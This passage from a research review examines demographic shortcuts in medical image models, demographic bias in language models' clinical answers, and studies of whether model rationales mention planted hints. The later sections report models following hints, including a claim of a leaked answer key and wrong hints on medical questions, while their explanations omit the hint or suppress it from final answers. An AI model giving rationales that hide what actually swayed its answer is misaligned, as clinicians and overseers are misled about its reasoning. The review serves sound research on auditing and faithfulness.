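4. Subtract a control. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy. The tester therefore shuffles ages and sexes among the matched patients, erases the directions these false data produce, and subtracts the average loss.

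What is left is called the excess:

excess = (change in AUC after erasing real age and sex) − (average change after erasing shuffled age and sex)

A consistently negative excess in matched patients indicates an overlap. Sharma repeated the matching 20 times because a single set of pairs could give a misleading result by chance.

The PAPILA collection of retinal photographs contains 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy eyes, and the healthy people are younger. Sharma took features from RETFound, a foundation model trained on 1.6 million retinal images. A glaucoma classifier using those features had an AUC of 0.826, and erasing age and sex lowered it by 0.057.

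Sharma could match 79 of the glaucoma eyes with healthy ones by age only, since there were too few pairs to divide by sex as well. On these eyes, erasure no longer lowered the AUC but raised it by 0.010 on average. Erasing the shuffled data lowered it by about 0.007, so the excess was +0.017. The excess was negative in only one of the 20 matchings. Sharma concludes that the earlier loss came from an age shortcut, because it disappeared when age no longer predicted glaucoma. The classifier had also learned something about glaucoma itself, because its AUC on the matched eyes was still about 0.77, while age and sex alone did no better than guessing.

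A comparison of healthy eyes in PAPILA illustrates the shortcut. The ten eyes with the highest glaucoma scores came from people 15 years older than those with the ten lowest. Yet a standard sign of glaucoma, the size of the hollow in the optic disc relative to the whole disc, was similar in both groups.

Matching on age alone can lead to the wrong conclusion. In three models that detect an enlarged heart on X-rays, a small loss remained after age matching in at least 18 of 20 attempts and would have been attributed to biology. The loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. Across all 12 combinations of model and disease, no overlap was large enough for the test to detect.

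### How far to trust the matched test

The test's resolution is 0.005 AUC. Sharma chose this value after planting pure age shortcuts in the data to check whether the test would misclassify them as overlaps. With one of the two models, it did so in three of six attempts, with false excesses of up to 0.005.

The test can also miss real overlaps. When Sharma shifted the features of glaucoma eyes by half a standard deviation in the age direction, erasure lowered AUC by 0.125 across all patients, but the excess in matched patients was only −0.007. The classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from related features. A sizable overlap in retinal images can therefore produce an excess barely larger than the test's resolution, so finding no overlap does not rule one out. The small number of pairs in PAPILA adds to the uncertainty.

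Sharma's conclusion about cataract is also hard to reconcile with the others. Sharma presents cataract as an age-related disease that the models detect without a shortcut, since they remained very accurate on age-matched eyes. However, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC by about 0.01 across all patients and by almost nothing after matching, a pattern that Sharma counts as a shortcut for glaucoma.

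As in Askari and Golnari's experiment, erasure removed only the information a linear probe can detect. After Sharma erased age from RETFound's features for PAPILA, a small neural network could still distinguish older patients from younger ones with an AUC of 0.80, down from 0.90. A more flexible disease classifier could still use that information. The matching covered only age and sex, so the results provide no evidence about race, and differences in cameras or hospitals could still have influenced them.

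Someone who can see only a model's scores can run a simpler version of the test by checking whether the score rises with age among healthy patients, and how much the AUC drops when sick and healthy patients are matched for age. For the RETFound classifier on PAPILA, the correlation with age was 0.26 and the drop was 0.042. After Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on the PAPILA images, as a developer would before releasing a product, the correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.50 and the drop to about 0.10. The overall AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, hardly changed, so it did not reveal that the shortcut had grown. The score-only version can detect that a score depends on age, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from an overlap.

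ShorT and the matched test measure a model's behavior across many patients. A clinician cannot use either one to determine whether age affected a particular patient's score, which a rationale would have to report.

### Would a model be fairer if it could not tell?

Petersen and colleagues argue that preventing models from encoding demographics is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, even if such encoding makes shortcuts possible.

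The strictest version of the remedy requires a model's features to have the same distribution in every group, so its predictions must also have the same distribution, even when one group has more disease. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the error rates of any two groups must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them. For example, if 30% of one group and 10% of the other are sick, the error rates must total at least 20%.

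A looser version requires the features to match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis, which allows for differences in prevalence. But sick patients in one group may have more severe disease, or more tissue that obscures the image, and a good model should score them differently. Forcing the features to match hides such differences and can require the model to treat similar patients differently because they belong to different groups. It also affects calibration. If risk scores are calibrated, about 30% of patients with a score of 30% have the disease. Except in unusual cases, the scores cannot remain calibrated in each group when the features are forced to match. In the networks of Yang and colleagues, smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to come with larger gaps in calibration.

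A model that meets either requirement on one dataset may not meet it on another. Neither requirement is needed to equalize error rates, which a developer can do more directly.

Their argument also applies to automated shortcut detectors. *ShortKit-ML* treats a shortcut as present when features still reveal an attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, which means only that the looser requirement fails. Most of its detectors therefore look for encoding or for differences between groups, and neither proves that a prediction relies on the attribute. The detectors also disagree. On CheXpert features, six to eight of the 13 flagged sex, but three of the 13 always flag a shortcut in artificial data that contain none.

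Some experiments nevertheless suggest that models are fairer when they encode less demographic information. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network for use at new hospitals, across 42 combinations of dataset, label and demographic attribute. On average, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps between groups at the new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the debiasing methods, adversarial training, which removes demographic information from the features, gave the fairest results at new hospitals.

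Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried a simpler remedy that requires no demographic data. They rotated, skewed, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training, hoping to disrupt demographic cues more than signs of disease. The table shows how much worse networks became at recognizing each attribute, and how the gap in error rates between groups changed in networks trained to detect disease.

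| Attribute | Fall in AUC for recognizing it | Error gap before | Error gap after | Relative change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17% | 0.055 | 0.052 | −5.45% |
| Age | 16.4% | 0.208 | 0.179 | −13.94% |
| Sex | 0.6% | 0.027 | 0.021 | −22.22% |

The reductions are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. For race, the gap shrank by 0.3 percentage points, and the uncertainty around each gap is many times that. The largest relative reduction was for sex, which networks could still recognize almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that the disease networks encoded less demographic information after the change, but the table gives little evidence that this narrowed the gaps. The distorted images may instead have made the networks better at ignoring many kinds of irrelevant detail.

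The results of Yang and colleagues are stronger, and they don't contradict Petersen and colleagues, who deny that low encoding guarantees fairness but don't deny that it can help. It seems reasonable to choose the model that encodes less about an attribute with no bearing on the disease if two models are equally accurate. The hospital would still have to compare error rates among its own patients.

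## Do language models change medical answers when only the patient's demographics change?

Researchers can test a language model with counterfactual pairs of clinical notes, which differ only in the patient's demographics. Unlike the tests for image models, this requires no retraining or access to the model's features, so it works even for commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have collected more than two million answers this way, and their conclusions range from pervasive bias to no bias that they could detect. Much of the disagreement comes from how they built the pairs and counted the differences.

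### Building the pairs

A case can test for demographic bias only if it leaves the model a judgment to make. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* began with six cases that stated the patient's self-reported pain rating. The models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, which left little room for the patient's race or sex to influence the answer. The researchers then replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior, such as pacing or grimacing.

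Researchers also had to choose how to convey race and sex. An explicit label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", makes clear what changed, but clinical notes seldom open that way, and a model may have learned to respond carefully to such words. A name is a more natural cue, but it also hints at age, class and region.

For this reason, the pain audit used two names for each group. Gemma 3, a small Google model, appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. On a ten-point scale, the other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above those for Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points above those for the other name, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the effect of that name would have looked like racial bias.

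Language models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Giving both versions of a case the same seed should remove some accidental differences. When the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3's decision on strong opioids differed between white men and other patients in 5.7% of pairs with the same seed and 19.3% of pairs with different seeds. However, two of the models in the audit did not accept a seed, and using the same seed made no difference in half of the configurations that did.

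The last problem is that making many comparisons produces false findings by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant when there is no real difference, so 1,386 independent comparisons with no real differences would produce about 69 false findings. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false finding, while controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

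### How often an answer changes on its own

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) measured how often a model changes its decisions when nothing about the patient changes. They ran a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Each run produced six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Across all pairs of runs on the same case, 8.7% of the decisions differed, which is the model's overall noise floor. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

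If an audit of the first model found that 10% of decisions changed when the patient's race changed, that would not show that race matters. That rate would be only 1.3 percentage points above the floor, and with just 16 cases, the floor could plausibly be between 5.6% and 11.7%.

It has not shown that race doesn't matter either. Let p be the probability that the model recommends intensive care for a white patient, and q the probability that it does so for an otherwise identical Black patient. If the auditor runs each version once, then

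expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

where the floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Because the effect of race is squared, a large effect adds little to the flip rate. An excess of 1.3 points could come from a shift of about 11 percentage points in every case, since 0.11² is about 0.013. The effect can even disappear completely. If the model recommends intensive care for 50% of white patients and 60% of Black patients, the expected flip rate is 50%, exactly the rate at which two runs for the same white patient would differ.

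The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. If race has no effect, flips should favor Black and white patients about equally often, however many there are. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a test that compares the two counts. The test needs only one run of each version, but it can miss a bias that favors Black patients in some cases and white patients in others.

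An auditor can reduce how often a model's decisions change between identical runs, but can't always eliminate these changes. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero eliminated the changes in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server still changed 2.3% of its decisions. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduced the first model's rate of change by only 39%.

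### Differences in emergency care

In the largest audit, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

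These differences held in all nine models and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers can still flip often while the totals stay the same. But random flips would not favor the same groups in nine models, so noise is unlikely to explain the main results.

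Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether a patient's gender changes how urgent models rate the case. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and changed only the name and gender within each pair. Five models assigned each case one of the five urgency levels that American triage nurses use. The models gave the two versions different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

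Young and Matthews also ran every pair with the name, age and gender removed and the pronouns made neutral. The two versions should then be identical, so the remaining flips roughly show how often answers flip by chance. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that flips gave the less urgent answer to the woman more often than to the man.

| Model | Flip rate, identity shown | Flip rate, identity removed | Ratio, identity shown | Ratio, identity removed |
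|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same flip rate, but for different reasons. Gemini hardly ever changed its answer when the patient's identity was removed, so nearly all of its flips must come from the name or gender. DeepSeek flipped just as often without the identity. But when the identity was shown, it rated the woman as less urgent than the man more than twice as often as the reverse. This imbalance, which the flip rate alone would not show, disappeared when the identity was removed. Nemotron's flip rate, the highest of the five, is mostly evidence of instability.

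The columns without identity only approximate the noise floor, because removing a patient's age makes some cases harder to judge and could make the answers less stable. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, whose answers changed in 0.4% of 500 repeated cases. The neutral versions may also have retained some trace of gender. When the researchers removed names and gender but kept age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They attribute this to age, but both versions give the same age, so leftover differences in wording or chance seem more likely explanations.

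When the models were asked to reason step by step before answering, the flip rate rose to 57.5% for DeepSeek and to 46.9% for both Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. Without a noise floor for that prompt, the increase could mean more sensitivity to gender or just less stable answers. Either way, writing out its reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more consistent.

Aljohani and colleagues had much less trouble with noise, because most of their open models gave identical answers on every run. They started with emergency cases that didn't mention race, language or social background, and added one such detail at a time. The prompt told the models to ignore these details. Overall, the added details changed 5.3% to 41.2% of answers, depending on the model, although the paper's separate figures for race and language reach 72%.

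Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0% of the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and adding "White" changed 15.9%. With both labels, the model lowered its urgency rating slightly more often than it raised it, by a net 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. Most of the effect seems to come from adding any racial label, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats two groups differently. Language had a clearer effect. The model rated 17.1% of cases as more urgent when told that the patient needed an interpreter, but only 4.8% when told that the patient spoke English.

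Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on triage cases, and it had the lowest overall rate of change, 5.3%. When they added that the patient was having a seizure, the model raised the urgency in every case, so it had not simply learned to ignore added information.

### Diagnoses and invented patients

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* looked at diagnoses instead of urgency. The researchers asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for the five most likely diagnoses in 50 cases that clinicians had written to apply equally to men and women. They ran the male and female versions of each case ten times and combined the results. The male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for the Google and DeepSeek models, 66% for Anthropic's and 78% for OpenAI's.

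The paper attributes these differences to sex bias but reports no comparison between two sets of ten runs for the same sex. Combining runs reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it, and a single change in fifth place counts as a mismatch. The lists for men and women also became less similar at higher temperatures, as they would if randomness caused part of the difference. The percentages don't measure whether either sex received worse diagnoses.

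In another experiment, the researchers removed the patient's sex and made the models guess it. The OpenAI model chose "female" in 70% of answers and Google's in 36%. All four models labeled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female, but these specialty results rest on very few patients because the 50 cases covered 44 specialties. When the researchers allowed the models to decline, OpenAI's always did, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of answers.

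Models also rely on stereotypes when they invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions in the United States. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points higher than in real American data for o3-mini and 31 points higher for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4, an earlier model, exceeded the real share by 15 points.

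In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 cited associations between disease and demographics in its reasoning traces, using phrases such as "more prevalent in". A model can therefore write about demographics when its task includes choosing them, but this does not show that it would do so after giving different treatment to two patients who differ only in demographics. The experiment also did not test whether these associations affect diagnosis.

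### No detected bias in pain treatment

The two *EQUITRIAGE* researchers found no detectable disadvantage for minority or female patients in their pain audit, published in November 2026. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without reasoning. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open ones of many sizes. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. They presented each patient as a man and a woman of each of four races, and compared the other seven identities with the white man.

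None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study, and only 25 were significant at the 5% level before correction. Six remained significant under a weaker correction, applied separately to each small set of comparisons within a model, and all six favored Black patients. For example, one DeepSeek configuration offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Changing the patient's identity changed answers a median of 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt.

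The evidence is strongest for pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, every identity's average rating was within 0.17 points of the white man's on the ten-point scale. The researchers could rule out differences much larger than a quarter of a point, and a quarter of a point is too small to matter clinically.

The opioid results are less certain. With only six cases, the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 16 points for every model and group, although most individual results were more precise. The study could therefore have missed a model that denied opioids to one additional Black patient in every ten.

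The cases also limit what the audit can show. Q-Pain's expert would offer a low-dose opioid in all 50 cases, so the audit cannot test whether a model is more willing to give unnecessary opioids to some groups. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so many of the decisions may have been too clear-cut for a modest bias to change.

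The choice of model affected the recommended dose much more than the patient's identity did. For the white man, one model recommended the higher dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended it in 6% of responses when a compressed version ran on the researchers' computer and in 31% when a commercial service ran the full version. The two installations also used different software, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital that tests one installation therefore cannot assume that another will behave the same way.

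### Why the results differ

The triage and pain results may conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek's flips in triage were lopsided, but the shares of men and women it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points. Young and Matthews could detect an imbalance of that size because they had more than 9,000 pairs, whereas the pain audit, with 50 cases, was too small to rule one out in opioid decisions.

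The influence of demographics also depends on the task. On Q-Pain, differences between the clinical cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, leaving little for race or sex to explain. A list of five possible diagnoses can change in many more ways than a pain rating. Averages can hide effects if a model disadvantages only a particular combination of race and sex. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied such combinations in triage.

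The results also depend on which demographic details are tested. Some of the clearest effects in the audit by Omar and colleagues involved housing, income and sexual orientation, none of which the pain audit tested. The pain audit also describes a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to prioritize patients wrongly, but race, language and insurance did not.

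An attribute's effect can depend on how the prompt conveys it. In *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the word for the patient's gender gave DeepSeek a ratio of 1.57, while Gemini's stayed at 1.00. Gemini's bias appeared only when the name changed too. How the patient writes can also matter. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered parts of patients' messages that had no clinical relevance. This changed the models' treatment advice, and the quality of that advice differed between gender groups, including groups based on the gender a model had inferred.

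Newer models may be less biased in simple tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different groups on the Q-Pain cases, whereas an audit of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no such difference. But progress can't fully explain this, since newer versions of Gemini and DeepSeek disadvantaged women in triage. Even for pain, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen estimated that women needed less medication.

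Small changes to the prompt can also alter what a model writes about demographics. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told six models that they were male doctors, female doctors or doctors of unspecified gender. In at least 91% of cases, a model's diagnosis was either right in all three roles or wrong in all three. But one Llama model gave the same judgment about whether the patient's gender was relevant in only 59% of cases.

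Omitting race from a rationale is a fault only if race changed the answer, and a single flipped pair doesn't establish that it did. DeepSeek's triage answers flipped about as often when the prompt didn't mention gender as when it did. An auditor who treated every flip as an effect of gender would therefore wrongly fault many rationales for omitting it.

To attribute an answer to race or gender, the auditor has to run both versions of the case many times and compare how often each answer appears. Matton and colleagues did this with their two nursing candidates. GPT-3.5's preference clearly reversed when they swapped the genders, but its rationales never cited gender, so they omitted a factor that influenced its choice.

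## How often do written rationales mention what swayed the answer?

To measure how often rationales mention race, an auditor must first find the answers that race changed, which takes many runs. Most research on rationales uses a simpler method, in which researchers plant a cue, such as a note that a professor favors option B. Such a cue is a biasing feature, something in the input that shifts the answer but should not. Planted cues often have large effects, and the researchers know in advance what a faithful rationale must mention.

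Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they showed models several solved examples before each question, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models then chose that position more often, but their reasoning traces did not mention the pattern.

In another experiment, Turpin and colleagues tested for social stereotypes. Each question asked the model to choose between two people without giving enough information to decide, according to Matton and colleagues, who reused the questions. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that made one person a slightly more plausible choice. Models sometimes chose according to a social bias and justified the choice with the weak evidence. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness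 is overstated*, an essay critical of this literature, accepts that Turpin's experiments refute the simplest picture of a reasoning trace, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The team added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training the models further to answer correctly raised the mention rate only modestly before it leveled off.

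### How to count a mention

Young's own study shows how researchers calculate a mention rate:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to that option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

Young tested 12 open reasoning models with hints on 498 questions about general knowledge and graduate-level science. The five hints that added text moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Two automated scorers then assessed the traces. One, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

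| What the hint claims | Answers moved | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
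| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The scorers' results differ most for the professor's opinion. If a trace mentions that opinion and then gives scientific reasons for the same option, it contains the phrase the phrase scorer looks for, but it may not present the opinion as a reason. The choice of scorer also changes which models look transparent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrase scorer, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as judge, at 68.3%.

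With Claude as judge, the models' mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure for the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed between the studies. A model's mention rate should therefore be read together with the hints and judge used to measure it.

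Some answers counted as swayed by a hint may have changed by chance, leaving their rationales with no influence to mention. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so we cannot tell how many answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, moved 186 of 5,976 answers. If a similar number moved by chance in the runs that mentioned an earlier conversation, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. Removing them could raise that row's mention rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

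The mention rate also differs between reasoning traces and final answers, which can include a short explanation. Young searched each for the telltale words. On average, about 87.5% of traces contained them, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, although final answers are also shorter than traces and leave out much else. A clinician who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

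### Wrong hints on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer. The hint was correct in one set of runs and wrong in the other.

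| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted wrong option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Rationale acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Answer changed after a correct hint | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Rationale acknowledged the correct hint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 51% for Claude covers all 100 runs with a wrong hint, including those in which it resisted. The mention rate was almost the same in the runs where it followed the hint (41 of 80). Claude followed the hint about as often when it mentioned it (41 of 51 runs) as when it did not (39 of 49), so mentioning the hint was no sign of resistance. With only 100 questions, the true mention rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 61%.

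Claude never acknowledged a correct hint, though only 11 of its answers changed in those runs. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found a similar asymmetry when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If demographic cues work the same way, a rationale might be least likely to mention the patient's sex when using it leads to the right answer.

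Afolabi and colleagues counted acknowledgments by searching for patterns that all contain the word "hint", so a rationale that referred only to "the answer provided in the prompt" would not count. They also deliberately excluded phrases such as "despite the hint". The patterns matched human judgment in spot checks, but the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds. The hint was blunt enough to read like an instruction, so it isn't surprising that the models followed it. Two of the models then justified the wrong option without referring to the hint, which is the worrying result.

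A second experiment tested whether the models' reasoning steps drove their answers. Each model gave up to five steps and quoted the passage of the question that each step relied on. The researchers blacked out one of these passages at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the deletions changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the steps often did not drive the answer.

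This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment removes part of the question rather than a step of the reasoning. When several findings point to the same diagnosis, the model can still answer correctly without one of them. In the paper's example, the researchers blacked out the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned the baby's hospital stays for bacterial infections. They also didn't rerun the unaltered questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a different model changed 8.7% of its decisions between identical runs, so noise could account for some of the changes in this experiment.

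The deletions corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong, which Afolabi and colleagues also treat as evidence against the rationales. This difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT, which had just eight wrong answers to correct.

A third experiment repeated Turpin's position test. In the solved examples, the correct answer was always option B. The models chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions where it was wrong, and no rationale mentioned position. The cue had almost no influence, so leaving it out did not make the rationales inaccurate.

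Finally, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. On five-point scales, the physicians rated ChatGPT the most accurate, at 4.03, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. They scored all three about the same for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10. The laypeople rated all three favorably and found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, but the physicians found Gemini's answers the least complete. None of the raters saw a rationale from a model that had been given a hint, so the ratings don't show whether readers would notice when a rationale leaves the hint out.

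### Facts that a rationale names and facts that mattered

Planted hints are unlike anything in an ordinary patient record. Matton and colleagues avoided them by testing the facts already in each question. For 30 MedQA questions, they removed one fact at a time and collected 50 responses to each version. They then compared two numbers for every fact:

actual influence = D(answers without the fact ‖ answers to the original question)

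stated influence = share of explanations implying that the fact mattered

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation between actual and stated influence across the facts in a question. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly.

The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59.

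One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer most, with a score of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which scored only 0.07. Either fact would seem reasonable to a reader, who therefore could not tell from the explanation alone that it was misleading.

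Age, sex and other demographic facts had little influence on the two GPT models' answers to these medical questions, and the models' explanations seldom cited them. This is consistent with faithful explanations, but it doesn't show whether the models would cite demographics if they did change the answer.

Demographics mattered more in the stereotype questions. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. GPT-4o was asked who is generally incompetent. It almost always answered that it could not tell and explained that the question was ambiguous. Removing the men's incomes made the question no clearer, but GPT-4o then often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning income had apparently made GPT-4o more cautious. Yet its explanations never cited income, which had the most influence on its answers. They always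 cited the men's tasks, which had almost no influence.

The omission in that case hid a safeguard, but GPT-3.5's explanations, which also left out income, hid a bias. When the researchers swapped the incomes, making the man who asked for help rich, GPT-3.5 chose him more than twice as often. Across all the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 still had the highest faithfulness score of the three models (0.75). A model with a good overall score can therefore still omit the factor a reader cares about.

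### Cues in images

Rationales seem to mention cues in images less often than cues in text. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi found that vision-language models rarely mention subtle image cues, even when specialized for reasoning. Moll and colleagues tested models on chest X-rays with planted cues, including a fake radiologist's opinion and a box drawn on the image. The text cues changed the explanations more than the image cues did, according to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026).

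*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) compared visual and written cues directly, using general models and nonmedical images. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model, for the color of a polygon and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. The model followed the marks in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those 44 its rationale didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 49 scenes, but only six of those 49 rationales mentioned neither cue. Adding the hint thus reduced errors with no cue mentioned from 80% to 12% of scenes, while total errors rose from 88% to 98%.

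Of those 49 rationales, 35 mentioned only the written hint, 3 mentioned only the marks on the image, and 5 mentioned both. An evaluator who accepted a mention of either cue would have missed that 41 of the 49 left out the marks.

The same study includes small tests of more recent commercial models. The table lists these models by the names the researchers recorded. Each question had misleading cues in both the image and the text.

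| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Of these, rationale mentioned a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 0 of 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | Polygon colors | 12 of 34 | 6 of 12 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 15 of 19 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Polygon colors | 15 of 36 | 13 of 15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | Polygon colors | 20 of 42 | 20 of 20 |

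On a third task, naming the color of a recolored object in a photograph, the Claude model followed the cues on 2 of 49 questions and the GPT model on none of 48. The samples are too small and the test conditions too varied to rank the companies. The results do show that in 2026 cues still sway models' answers without being mentioned in their rationales, and that the same model can never mention a cue on one task but mention it half the time on another.

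Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues made it disclose cues more often but did not reduce its errors. In Rahimiakbar and colleagues' test on 40 polygon scenes, the model gave 39 wrong answers both with and without the instruction, while the number of wrong answers that came with an acknowledgment rose from 33 to 39.

These marks were visible and easy to describe, unlike the diffuse traces of race that Gichoya and colleagues found in X-rays.

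### Can a rationale be faithful without naming the cue?

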